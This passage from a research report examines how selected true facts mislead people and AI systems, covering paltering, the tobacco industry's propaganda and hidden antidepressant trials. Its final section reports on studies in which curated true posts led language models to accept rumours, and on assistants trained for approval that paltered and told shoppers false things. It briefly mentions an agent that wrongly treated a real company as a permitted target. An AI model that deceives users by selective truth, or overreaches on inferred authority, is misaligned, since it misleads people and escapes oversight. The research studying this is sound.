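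Deception-averse senders can also make compulsory disclosure less useful. In the single-ball version, some of them withheld a good ball when the urn was yellow, which made their silence informative. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that forced senders to show the ball. The correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept making the same mistakes, and rose to only 0.34 if they judged the balls better.

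### How certain people become

Most of these experiments show that selective truths shift people's beliefs, but not that they make people certain of a falsehood. The students who read one side of a legal case gave ranges that covered about half of the possible votes. Enke asked people for their best estimate but not how sure they were of it.

The urn experiment comes closest to measuring certainty, because receivers stated a probability. Suppose a sender with 50 balls shows three As, which the sender could usually do even if the urn were yellow. A naive receiver would multiply the odds of red by 4.5 for each A and be 99% sure of red. Farina and colleagues' regression on the receivers' answers implies that the average receiver put the probability of red at about 72%, while an aware listener who knew how these senders behaved would have put it at about 63%.

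An average of 72% could mean that everyone was slightly too trusting, or that a quarter of receivers were 99% sure and the rest gave the correct 63%. The researchers found that a simple mixture of naive and aware receivers could account for the pattern of mistakes across their six versions, and most of Enke's consistent participants also fell into one group or the other. Selective truths may therefore make a minority nearly certain of a falsehood while hardly misleading the majority, which may be enough for a speaker who needs to convince only some of the audience.

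People outside the laboratory may be easier or harder to mislead than the participants in these experiments. Newspaper readers rarely know how many facts a reporter had to choose from, and a campaign can go on for years, while the experiments used a handful of numbers or balls. But readers can look for a second source, which none of the participants could do.

### Are lies more persuasive?

A speaker may be able to persuade people almost as well with selected true facts as with false statements. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, used language models to write news articles with a positive or negative slant. Some articles contained only true statements picked from mainstream news reports, some exaggerated, and some made things up. In a randomised experiment, the lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions,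 but no larger than the selected facts did.

The coin example suggests why this might happen. A liar can report ten heads without flipping the coin 30 times, but an invented head gives a naive listener no more evidence than a real one. On a subject the press covers heavily, a writer can usually find enough true statements to support either slant, so inventing more adds little. Lies should have a bigger advantage where few or no true facts support the falsehood. The experiment also measured general feelings and opinions, which many facts can influence. Convincing readers that a specific event happened when it didn't might well require a lie.

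True statements may have an advantage over false ones. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 participants in total, using messages written by people and by language models. Messages meant to be truthful were more persuasive than messages designed to be false, and people were more willing to share them. Persuasion depended mainly on whether a message seemed true, while sharing depended more on positive emotion and on whether the message would help people connect with others.

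The findings of Allen and colleagues and of Fay and colleagues are compatible because the two groups made different comparisons. Allen and colleagues compared lies with true statements that supported the same conclusion, while Fay and colleagues compared messages meant to be true with messages meant to be false. If people believe a message because it seems true, a speaker who misleads with selected true facts can benefit as much as an honest one. The success of true messages therefore doesn't show that audiences end up with true beliefs.

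Other evidence suggests that people who tell the truth can be only slightly more likely to be believed than people who lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had 100 students each record two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and one for which they could make up a story. The students earned $10 if they convinced a viewer that a video was about a real event. The 193 viewers knew about this reward and knew that half the videos were false. They believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones.

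These viewers had to judge whether a stranger was lying, with little to go on except the stranger's manner and story. Readers in the experiments by Fay and colleagues judged the messages themselves, and a message designed to be false may contain claims that don't sound right. A selective speaker has less to fear from either kind of scrutiny because they don't have to make anything up.

### Why speakers prefer to tell the truth, and what happens when listeners find out

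Speakers overestimate how persuasive the truth is. The students in the video experiment predicted that viewers would believe 67% of their true videos and 51% of their false ones. They were about right about the false videos, but viewers believed far fewer of the true ones than they expected. In a separate survey of 1,011 Americans, people thought that the same statement would be 19 to 26 percentage points more likely to convince someone if it was true. In one scenario, a car buyer asks whether the seller's dog ever travelled in the car.

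Whether people expect a lie to convince others affects how often they lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let another 276 students choose which kind of video to make. When a convincing lie paid twice as much as a convincing truth, 33% chose to lie. When lying still paid double but the students no longer had to convince anyone, 81% lied. Many students in the first group seem to have told the truth because they thought a lie would fail. Dislike of lying can't explain the difference, since it should have held back both groups.

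Neither group had the option of misleading viewers with true statements. A speaker who wants the listener to believe something false, but thinks only the truth is convincing, has a reason to mislead this way. People also tend to see it as less dishonest than lying. In early tests of information manipulation theory, participants rated false statements as more deceptive than the theory's other ways of misleading people. In a later study in Hong Kong, participants counted false and irrelevant statements as deceptive, but not incomplete or vague ones.

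Paltering is common in negotiations, where many people prefer it to lying. Rogers and colleagues, who devised the example of the car that starts in the cold, surveyed executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. More than half said they had paltered in at least some of their negotiations. In the experiments that followed, negotiators who paltered tended to get better deals than those who told the truth, but were more likely to reach no deal.

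People who had paltered, or used true statements to mislead, pointed out that their statements were true, while the people they had misled cared about the false impression and were especially critical when the palter came in response to a direct question. Negotiators who discovered that someone had paltered to them trusted that person less and were less willing to negotiate with them again.

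## Selective reporting in scientific research

Selective reporting can mislead the public about science even when every study is honest, because some studies of a small effect will point the wrong way by chance, and those may be the only ones reported. It can also happen without anyone planning it, when researchers and journals lose interest in disappointing results.

### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and a few months later doctors showed that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and decided to counter the findings with other research. In 1954 their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the studies that suited the industry. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this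 the Tobacco Strategy. The industry promoted independent research that happened to favour smoking, and also funded more research and published only the favourable results.

It is hard to tell from history alone how much this delayed regulation, because smoking was popular and the companies also gave money to politicians. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove the propaganda while keeping everything else the same.

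The scientists in the model compare two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. They all know that option A works half the time. Option B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each scientist starts with a random belief about which it is. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A, which produces no new evidence about B. The scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network and update by Bayes' theorem. A run ends when they are all more than 99% sure that B is better, or when they have all settled on A.

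Policymakers in the model do no research. They start out sceptical, with a random belief between 0 and 50% that B is better. Each hears from a fixed number of scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every study and passes on only those in which B did worse than A. Weatherall and colleagues tried between 4 and 50 scientists, between 1 and 1,000 trials of B per study, and success rates for B from 51% to 70%. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each setting, leaving out the runs in which the scientists themselves got the answer wrong (at most a tenth).

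The policymakers came to believe the truth slightly later than the scientists when there was no propagandist. With the propagandist, in many settings, the policymakers became almost certain that A was better while the scientists became almost certain of the opposite.

### Why the scientists and the policymakers disagree

Suppose 20 scientists each try B on ten patients, and B works 55% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. On average, a study has one more success than failure, which gives 0.29 bits of evidence that B is better. But about 26% of studies have more failures than successes. These have about three extra failures on average, which gives 0.88 bits of evidence that B is not better.

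The propagandist therefore has about five misleading studies to pass on each round, which together provide 4.6 bits of evidence for the falsehood. A policymaker who also hears from ten of the scientists gets 2.9 bits of evidence for the truth, so the policymaker's belief moves 1.7 bits a round towards the falsehood. A scientist who sees only three studies a round, their own and those of two neighbours, has much less evidence than the policymaker, but nobody has selected it, so the scientist's belief moves 0.9 bits a round towards the truth.

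Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. The table shows how many of the 20 scientists a policymaker has to hear from for the truth to win on average.

| How often B works | Patients per study | Studies that favour A by chance | Scientists the policymaker must hear | The same, if repeated studies count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 16 | 9 |
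| 55% | 20 | 25% | 10 | 7 |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 2 | 2 |
| 70% | 10 | 5% | 1 | 1 |

In the main version of Weatherall and colleagues' model, a study counts twice if a policymaker hears about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When they removed this double counting, the propagandist became less effective, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists.

A research budget spent on many small studies gives the propagandist far more misleading evidence to report than the same budget spent on a few large ones. A study ten times as large provides, on average, ten times as much evidence for the truth. But the amount of misleading evidence per study hardly changes, because fewer studies mislead and those that do are more strongly misleading.

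Adding scientists can leave policymakers worse informed. If policymakers only have time to hear from ten, then going from 20 scientists to 50 gives them no more honest evidence but gives the propagandist two and a half times as many misleading studies to share. A long scientific debate also helps whichever side is already winning over policymakers. Earlier work with similar models found that scientists who share less with each other take longer to agree but are more likely to be right. When there is a propagandist, that delay can leave the public worse informed.

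Weatherall and colleagues say that their policymakers update rationally on all the evidence available to them, but these policymakers are naive listeners in this report's terms because they treat the propagandist's studies like any others. Suppose the propagandist passes on five typical misleading studies. A naive policymaker concludes from them that the odds are about 21 to 1 that A is better. An aware policymaker, who knows the propagandist's rule and knows that 20 scientists tested B, would expect about ten unfavourable studies if B were worse. Hearing of only five is therefore evidence that B is better, and the number of studies alone favours B by about 15 to 1.

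Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust for filtering in some way like this. They also warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

### Paying for studies, and reporting both sides

In the second version of the model, the propagandist runs honest experiments on B and publishes only the ones that favour A. The propagandist always does best by running the smallest possible studies. Suppose the propagandist can run 1,000 trials of B, which works 55% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of favouring A. A hundred studies of ten trials each would produce about 26 that favour A, which together provide 23 bits of evidence for A. A thousand studies of one trial each would produce about 450 failures, which provide 130 bits, and policymakers would see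 none of B's successes.

In the version of the model where the propagandist can't use independent scientists' results, adding more of these scientists always helps the policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's studies is often the better strategy for the propagandist. It costs less, and nobody can dismiss the studies because of who paid for them.

Journalists can unintentionally have a weaker version of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way, and according to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policymakers' only source and reported one study for each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly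 than if the journalist had picked two studies at random. In the example with ten patients per study, a typical study favouring B is only slightly stronger than a typical one favouring A, so balanced reporting provides about a quarter as much net evidence as random reporting.

The model shows that the tobacco industry's propaganda strategy could have worked without any fraudulent studies. It cannot show that propaganda delayed tobacco regulation, but the model and the industry's own documents together make a fairly strong case that it did.

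### Sound research on other causes

A company can also draw attention away from its product by supporting good research on something else. Philosophers of science call this industrial distraction. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) describes how the tobacco industry's research committee favoured work on other explanations for lung cancer, such as stress, infection and genetics. According to the History News Network, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds spent more than $45 million in the 1970s and 1980s on research into the causes of cancer and other diseases, at universities including Harvard and Yale. The industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper, a government scientist who had sound evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer.

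Suppose that lung cancer is becoming more common and, for simplicity, that only cigarettes and asbestos could explain the rise. Before learning of the rise, someone thought each had a 50% chance of being a cause, independently of the other. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the rise rules out the 25 in which neither is a cause. Cigarettes are a cause in 50 of the remaining 75, or 67%. If this person then learns that asbestos is a cause, 50 cases remain, and cigarettes are a cause in 25 of them, so the probability that cigarettes are a cause falls back to 50%.

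Knowing who paid for the asbestos research doesn't undo this step, because the finding is true. But it should make the listener look for the missing evidence, such as cancer rates among smokers never exposed to asbestos.

Distraction is also weaker than the tobacco strategy in that it can't make people certain of a falsehood. Pointing to another cause can cancel the evidence that the rise in cancer provided against cigarettes, but it can't push belief that cigarettes cause cancer below the 50% where it started. This leaves people unsure, which may be enough for a company that wants to delay regulation.

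A related method is to fund scientists whose approach already tends to give convenient answers. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of a class of heart drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats, the measure by which some researchers judged them. Industry funded that work but not the studies that counted deaths, which later showed that the drugs increased patients' risk of death.

### What the journals left out about antidepressants

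In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results more readily than negative ones. In his worst case, journals would be filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance when there is none (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). Measuring the problem requires access to unpublished results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this access for new drugs in the United States, because a company seeking approval must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, whatever the results.

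*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the published papers. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable.

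A doctor who read every paper would therefore have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful. Suppose the doctor wanted to know whether such trials succeed 90% or 50% of the time. If the papers were a fair sample, they would favour 90% by about 14 billion to 1, but the FDA's complete record favours 50% by more than a quadrillion to 1. The more important question is how well the drugs work. The complete record also showed a benefit over a placebo, but the selection made the average benefit look 32% larger than it was.

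Turner and Matthews's team couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors reading the journals didn't see them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013. The table shows the benefit in standard deviations of symptom scores.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
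|---|---|---|
| Positive trials according to the FDA | 38 of 74 (51%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Positive trials according to the journals | 48 of 51 (94%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Benefit over placebo in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Benefit over placebo in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Reporting had improved. Journals accurately reported 47% of the newer trials that were not positive, compared with 11% of the older ones. For the two most recent drugs, the published record matched the FDA's files. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared for the newer drugs as a group, although those were the doses that had done well in trials.

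The record for one of the newer drugs, vilazodone, was still badly distorted. The company ran seven trials. Five failed, and only the two that succeeded appeared in journals. A single paper reported two failed trials of another newer drug, desvenlafaxine. It combined their data, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and put the resulting positive finding in the abstract. The separate negative results were on the fifth page of the results section.

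A reader could hardly have spotted the gaps from the papers alone. Statisticians often look for missing trials by plotting each trial's result against its size, since a shortage of small, disappointing trials makes the plot lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no sign of lopsidedness in the plots for any of the 12 older drugs, even though 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials had unpublished results.

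### What a public list of trials reveals

Readers can use a public register of planned trials to find out how many trials the published ones were selected from, which they can't learn from the journals. People who know how much data there should be are much harder to mislead, as in Gao's model of selective disclosure.

If doctors had been able to consult such a list for the older antidepressants, they would have seen 48 successes out of 74 trials, with 23 results missing, instead of 48 out of 51. They would have concluded that at least 65% of the trials had succeeded, even if all the missing ones had failed. The true figure was 51%, because 11 of the published successes were not really successes. A good register therefore also records each trial's main outcome in advance, so that readers can check whether the paper reports the same one. Readers who caught all 11 would have counted 37 clear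 successes out of 74, or 50%.

Readers who knew that some trials were unpublished would have had good reason to suspect unfavourable results. Across the two comparisons, 29 antidepressant trials never appeared in journals, and 28 of them had negative or questionable results. This inference is an example of unravelling, and it depends on the reader knowing that the missing result exists. In other fields, a missing result may be weaker evidence of an unfavourable finding, since some researchers never get round to reporting their work.

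Researchers have to register a trial before anyone knows the result, or they could leave the failures unregistered. Under American rules, described in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers must register most drug trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must then post a summary of the results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

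The official American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law required many trials to be registered and their results reported.

Trials of the newer antidepressants offer some evidence that registration helped. Turner and colleagues give registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 appeared in journals in some form. They give none for the other eight, six of which were never published. But the unregistered trials may mostly date from before journals required registration. Lawsuits and bad publicity about hidden antidepressant trials may also have pushed companies to report more.

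Some journals now use a format called Registered Reports, in which they decide whether to publish a study before anyone has run it, so the result can't affect the decision. More than 300 journals had adopted the format or offered it as an option by late 2021, but few of the major medical ones had.

Registers are less useful against the tobacco strategy, because a policymaker would have to take the trouble to look up whether the propagandist's studies were typical. They hardly help against industrial distraction, because the missing research may never have been planned.

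### How many trials report their results

Many researchers still don't report their trial results. The FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely past their legal deadline. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Reporting is slow even for successful drugs. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that results from 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took, on average, longer than the one-year limit to appear.

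The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. It has rarely used its powers, and by 2022 it could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. It does send formal warnings, and Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that Duchesnay and Addex received them in October 2026.

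Because the register is public, outsiders can do some of the checking. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists each overdue trial, its sponsor and how many days late it is.

The law also has gaps. It exempts the earliest human trials, known as phase 1, and this seems to reduce reporting. In *Seamless trials in oncology*, a study of cancer trials that run several stages together, 55% of the combined phase 1 and 2 trials had posted results, compared with 17% of those registered only as phase 1. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* notes that some researchers avoid the deadline by leaving a finished trial marked as "ongoing". *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* cites figures showing that researchers registered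 up to 16–18% of trials funded by the U.S. National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022 late, and posted results on time for only about half.

Many European trials also fail to report their results. In 2018, Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting* described an Oxford study of 7,274 trials that were due to report on the EU's older register. Only 49.5% had done so, and companies had reported more often than universities and hospitals. The reporting requirement then came from a guideline. A stricter law took effect in 2022, and Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* gives the first figures under it. Of 234 trials that were due, 116 had reported on time and 20 late, while 98 had made no substantive results public.

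Bruckner and his colleagues also opened the documents that researchers had uploaded as results. In 47 of them, the researchers had left out data on a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. A register that only counts uploads would have shown these trials as complete.

European regulators replied within weeks after 20 health groups complained in June 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) says that sponsors now get email reminders and that national authorities can see which trials are overdue. By the end of the year, the regulators also plan to publish the number of trials with results. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* welcomes this but points out that the public still can't see which sponsors are breaking the law. The regulators also haven't promised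 to check the contents of the uploaded documents. The United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on these checks and often sends results back several times before they meet basic standards.

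## Language models as targets and sources of selective truth

Documents that present only selected facts can mislead a language model that summarises them, and the model can mislead its users by leaving facts out of its summary. Researchers have tested both, but they have learned more about models that read misleading truths than about models that omit facts.

### True posts that suggest a rumour

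*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true posts could lead a language model to accept a rumour that none of the posts stated. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended this work and looked for a defence. The models in these experiments stood in for systems such as Grok Bot, which searches posts on the social network X and pieces them together into accounts of events.

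The material came from Twitter posts about six news events of 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris, the siege of a café in Sydney and the Germanwings plane crash. It contained 4,950 factual posts and 1,090 rumours. For each rumour, a language model chose true information about the same event and arranged it into a short feed that hinted at the rumour without presenting it as fact.

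The models first read the feed, wrote their own account of what had happened, and rated their confidence in it. The researchers then showed them the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. Each of the 14 models did this five times per rumour, and twelve accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. The average acceptance rate was 74.4% for the eight proprietary models and 70.3% for the six whose weights anyone can download.

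The feeds caused most of this. In a test with 158 of the rumours, three small models rated them true 57% to 89% of the time when given the feeds, and at most 5.5% of the time when given no posts.

| Models, from smaller or older to larger or newer | Share of runs in which they accepted the rumour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full size | 85.5%, 72.7%, 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3, 3.5 and 4.5 | 91.5%, 76.7%, 42.4% |
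| Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 55.4%, 67.1%, 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters | 71.6%, 79.2%, 76.8% |

The first paper concluded that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but the evidence for this is weak. In the larger study, telling two small models to reason step by step raised their acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours by 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points. But among the GPT-4.1 and Claude models, the larger or newer ones accepted fewer. Perhaps the weakest models miss the implication, stronger ones infer and accept it, and the strongest recognise that it is unconfirmed. The newest model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025 and accepted the fewest rumours, so these figures may overstate how easily the best models of late 2026 would be misled.

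The result also depended on how well the feed was put together. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, feeds that a model produced in one step led to acceptance in 26.8% of runs, and feeds revised over several rounds did so in 77.0%. Longer feeds were not always more persuasive. One model accepted most rumours when feeds had 11 to 15 posts and fewer when they had 16 to 20, although the feeds also differed in content.

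Hu and colleagues describe the models as overconfident. For 56 of the 84 pairs of model and event, the model both stated a confidence of 0.8 or more and accepted the rumour in at least half of all runs. But the models gave that confidence before they saw the rumour, and it referred to their own account of events. A model could be 90% sure that a police officer was at the scene early and later died, then accept the claim that he was the first to die while being much less sure of it. The figures therefore show that models often accepted a rumour after giving a confident account, but they don't measure how sure the models were of the rumour itself.

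### Supplying a link that nobody reported

In one of the study's examples, posts mentioned the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The model inferred that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of the deaths. In the Sydney case, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports about hostages, and the model inferred that there were 13 hostages.

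The model that named the first victim read a relationship into the posts that they didn't contain, a mistake it could have made even if nobody had selected the posts. The naive listener's mistake about the coin is different, because that listener understands each reported flip and overlooks only how the speaker picked it.

Hu and colleagues mention a case with no manipulative speaker, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent came across a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and whose systems it could reach from the exercise network. The agent inferred from these two facts that the company was part of the exercise, but neither fact showed that anyone had authorised an attack on the company.

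A speaker can exploit both mistakes at once by choosing facts that suggest a link and leaving out those that would disprove it. A listener who corrects for only one mistake can still make the other. For example, someone who suspects that the posts were picked to make Merabet look like the first victim may discount them but still think they describe the order of events.

Hu and colleagues looked for signs that models join posts together in this way in a further experiment with six open models and 223 misleading feeds. They removed the post that most raised a model's belief in the rumour when shown alone. This lowered belief by about 3.9 bits more on average than removing another post at random. When they inserted the influential posts into ordinary reports about the same events, belief changed by only about 0.1 bits on average. The posts' influence therefore depended on the posts around them,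 whereas independent pieces of evidence would each be worth the same number of bits in any feed.

That doesn't prove a mistake, because sound evidence, like the fingerprints in the kitchen, can behave in the same way. To check this, the researchers built artificial worlds in which they knew which conclusions followed from which facts. The posts influenced the models at least as unevenly when they established the conclusion as when they only hinted at it. We therefore can't find unsupported conclusions by measuring which facts influenced a model, and have to check what those facts support.

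### Accepting a rumour is not always a mistake

In this study, "rumour" covers claims labelled either false or unverified in the original dataset. Because an unverified claim may be true, the acceptance rates measure how often models accepted claims that the posts did not establish, not how often they accepted false claims.

Some of the feeds also came close to stating the rumour. For example, the feed for the rumour that the suspect in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa had converted to Islam mentioned reports of a conversion. A reader who accepted the rumour had to trust those reports but had to infer little else.

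Evidence can also support a claim without establishing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people died in an attack and the first victim must have been one of the five who were present when it began. Before learning who was there, we would give each person a 10% chance of being the first victim. Learning that a particular person was present raises that person's chance to 20%, which is a little over one bit of evidence. It would be reasonable to say that the report supports the claim that this person was the first victim, though the claim is still probably false. In the main experiment the models could answer only "true" or "false", so the results don't show whether an answer of "true" reflected weak support or certainty.

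Tests with a known correct answer avoid this difficulty. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) asked nine models factual questions about Iran, in English and Farsi, and added a hint that was true but pointed towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, and in the worst case the models chose the suggested answer 77% of the time. The models often misjudged the hints when shown them alone, yet still used them in their answers. This is better evidence that true statements can lead models to false conclusions, though each question included only a single hint, not a long one-sided record.

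### Votes and judges

A system that uses several models might catch an error made by one. Hu and colleagues tried two such systems. In the first, five runs of a model voted on each rumour, and the majority accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family.

Voting improves accuracy when each voter is usually right and their mistakes are independent, but reduces it when each voter is usually wrong. Five independent voters who each accept a rumour 72% of the time would accept it by majority 86% of the time. The actual majorities accepted fewer rumours than this, probably because runs of one model on one feed tend to give the same answer, so five votes carry little more information than one.

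In the second arrangement, another model, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the table, acted as a judge. It read the original feed and all five written accounts, including their reasoning and stated confidence, and accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. It had accepted 76.8% when it read the feeds on its own. Reviewing the accounts may have helped a little, though the two tasks were not identical. A stronger judge might do better, but its only evidence would still be the same feed.

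Five accounts of one feed all rest on the same evidence, like five newspaper stories based on one wire report. Hu and colleagues suggest that when one model passes a summary to another, the first should record which posts support each conclusion and which connections it added. The next reader could then tell whether a claim repeats an earlier inference or comes from a second source.

### A monitor that looks for direct support

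Hu and colleagues built a defence called Grounded Monitor, which checks the posts before the model gives its verdict. A separate model classifies each post by whether it would establish the claim if accurate, only makes the claim plausible, counts against it, or is irrelevant to it. The monitor raises an alarm if the feed as a whole promotes the claim but no single post establishes it.

Their example is the claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make this plausible, but even a hundred of them would not establish it, whereas one post accurately quoting an official closure notice would. The threshold for "promoting" a claim is low, since two posts that favour it in a feed of seven are enough if none counts against it.

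The researchers tested the monitor with four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, using the same process to make all the feeds. When the monitor raised an alarm, the model saw a warning that no post established the claim. The models could also now answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour and wrong for a true claim. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a second version, with fictional names and rewritten feeds, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

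A model that accepted no claims would have been right 66.4% of the time, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% in the version with fictional names, and each scored lower with the real names. Much of the improvement with the monitor could therefore come from the models simply becoming more reluctant to accept claims. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the new "uncertain" option.

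The monitor itself found direct support in 6.3% of the feeds for rumours and 38.8% of the feeds for true claims. It found none in about six in ten feeds for true claims, and nearly all of those feeds promoted their claims strongly enough to set off the alarm. A model that accepted a claim only when there was no alarm would have been right about 74% of the time.

The monitor raises false alarms partly because it never combines posts. Two altitude readings taken at different times can establish that a plane was descending quickly, but neither reading can do so alone. Hu and colleagues propose extending the monitor to identify the premises a conclusion needs and link each one to a post.

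If the posts are true and the monitor labels them correctly, a claim that one of them establishes must be true. An alarm is much less informative. The monitor guards against unreported links by requiring proof, and ten heads don't prove that a coin is heads-biased, whether they come from an impartial speaker or from one who hid 20 tails. The monitor would flag both reports, so an alarm doesn't distinguish a fair sample from a selected one.

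### What training for approval does to a speaker

A model that talks to customers often has information they lack. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps a shopper choose among products. The shopper sees only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features, in which some entries may be blank. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

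The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for replies people rate highly. A second language model checked the replies for paltering and three other kinds of misleading language, including claims without evidence. After training, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating. Paltering rose by 57.8%, the largest increase of the four.

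Paltering rose much less in other settings, by 7.9% across 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant and by 4.1% on political questions. The shopping task may produce more paltering because an honest answer often disappoints the customer.

False statements also increased. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, told the shopper that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

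| What the assistant's data showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. After the training, its claims followed those estimates much less closely, so the training had not simply reduced the model's knowledge.

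Paltering also did more damage after training. The researchers estimated how much each of four kinds of misleading language lowered the value of the shopper's choice, holding the other three fixed. Before training, a palter lowered it by 0.49 on their scale and an unverified claim by 0.58. After training, the reduction from a palter rose to 0.89, while the reduction from an unverified claim was 0.53.

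All these figures depend on what counts as paltering. When volunteers labelled the replies for the four kinds of misleading language, they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. The model that did the labelling matched the majority of volunteers in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of them agreed. The model seems reliable for blatant examples, but borderline ones may not have a clear answer.

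### Why a rule against false statements is not enough

A developer who penalises every false sentence would catch an assistant that invents a feature, but not one that praises a product's screen when the shopper has asked about its battery. Checking each sentence of that reply against the product table would reveal no error, because the false impression comes from the reply as a whole and from what it leaves out.

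Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, warn that a model pursuing a goal of its own might prefer misleading truths because they are the hardest kind of deception to detect and penalise. This is plausible, but the shopping experiment doesn't test it. Its training rewarded satisfaction, and lies and palters increased together. To learn whether penalising lies makes a model palter instead, researchers would have to add the penalty and measure lies and palters again.

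*Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, by Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, describes a test in which a model can deceive without making a false statement. The model plays a corporate lobbyist who proposes amendments to real bills. The amendments must benefit a particular company while making that company hard to identify. Each proposal is only legal wording, so it may contain no factual claim to check.

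Ordinary business goals can change how a model presents facts even if nobody asks it to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models 160 scenarios in fields such as finance, healthcare and education. Each scenario had six facts, three in favour of a decision and three against. In one version, the model wrote a neutral summary for the person making the decision. In the other, it wrote the summary on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

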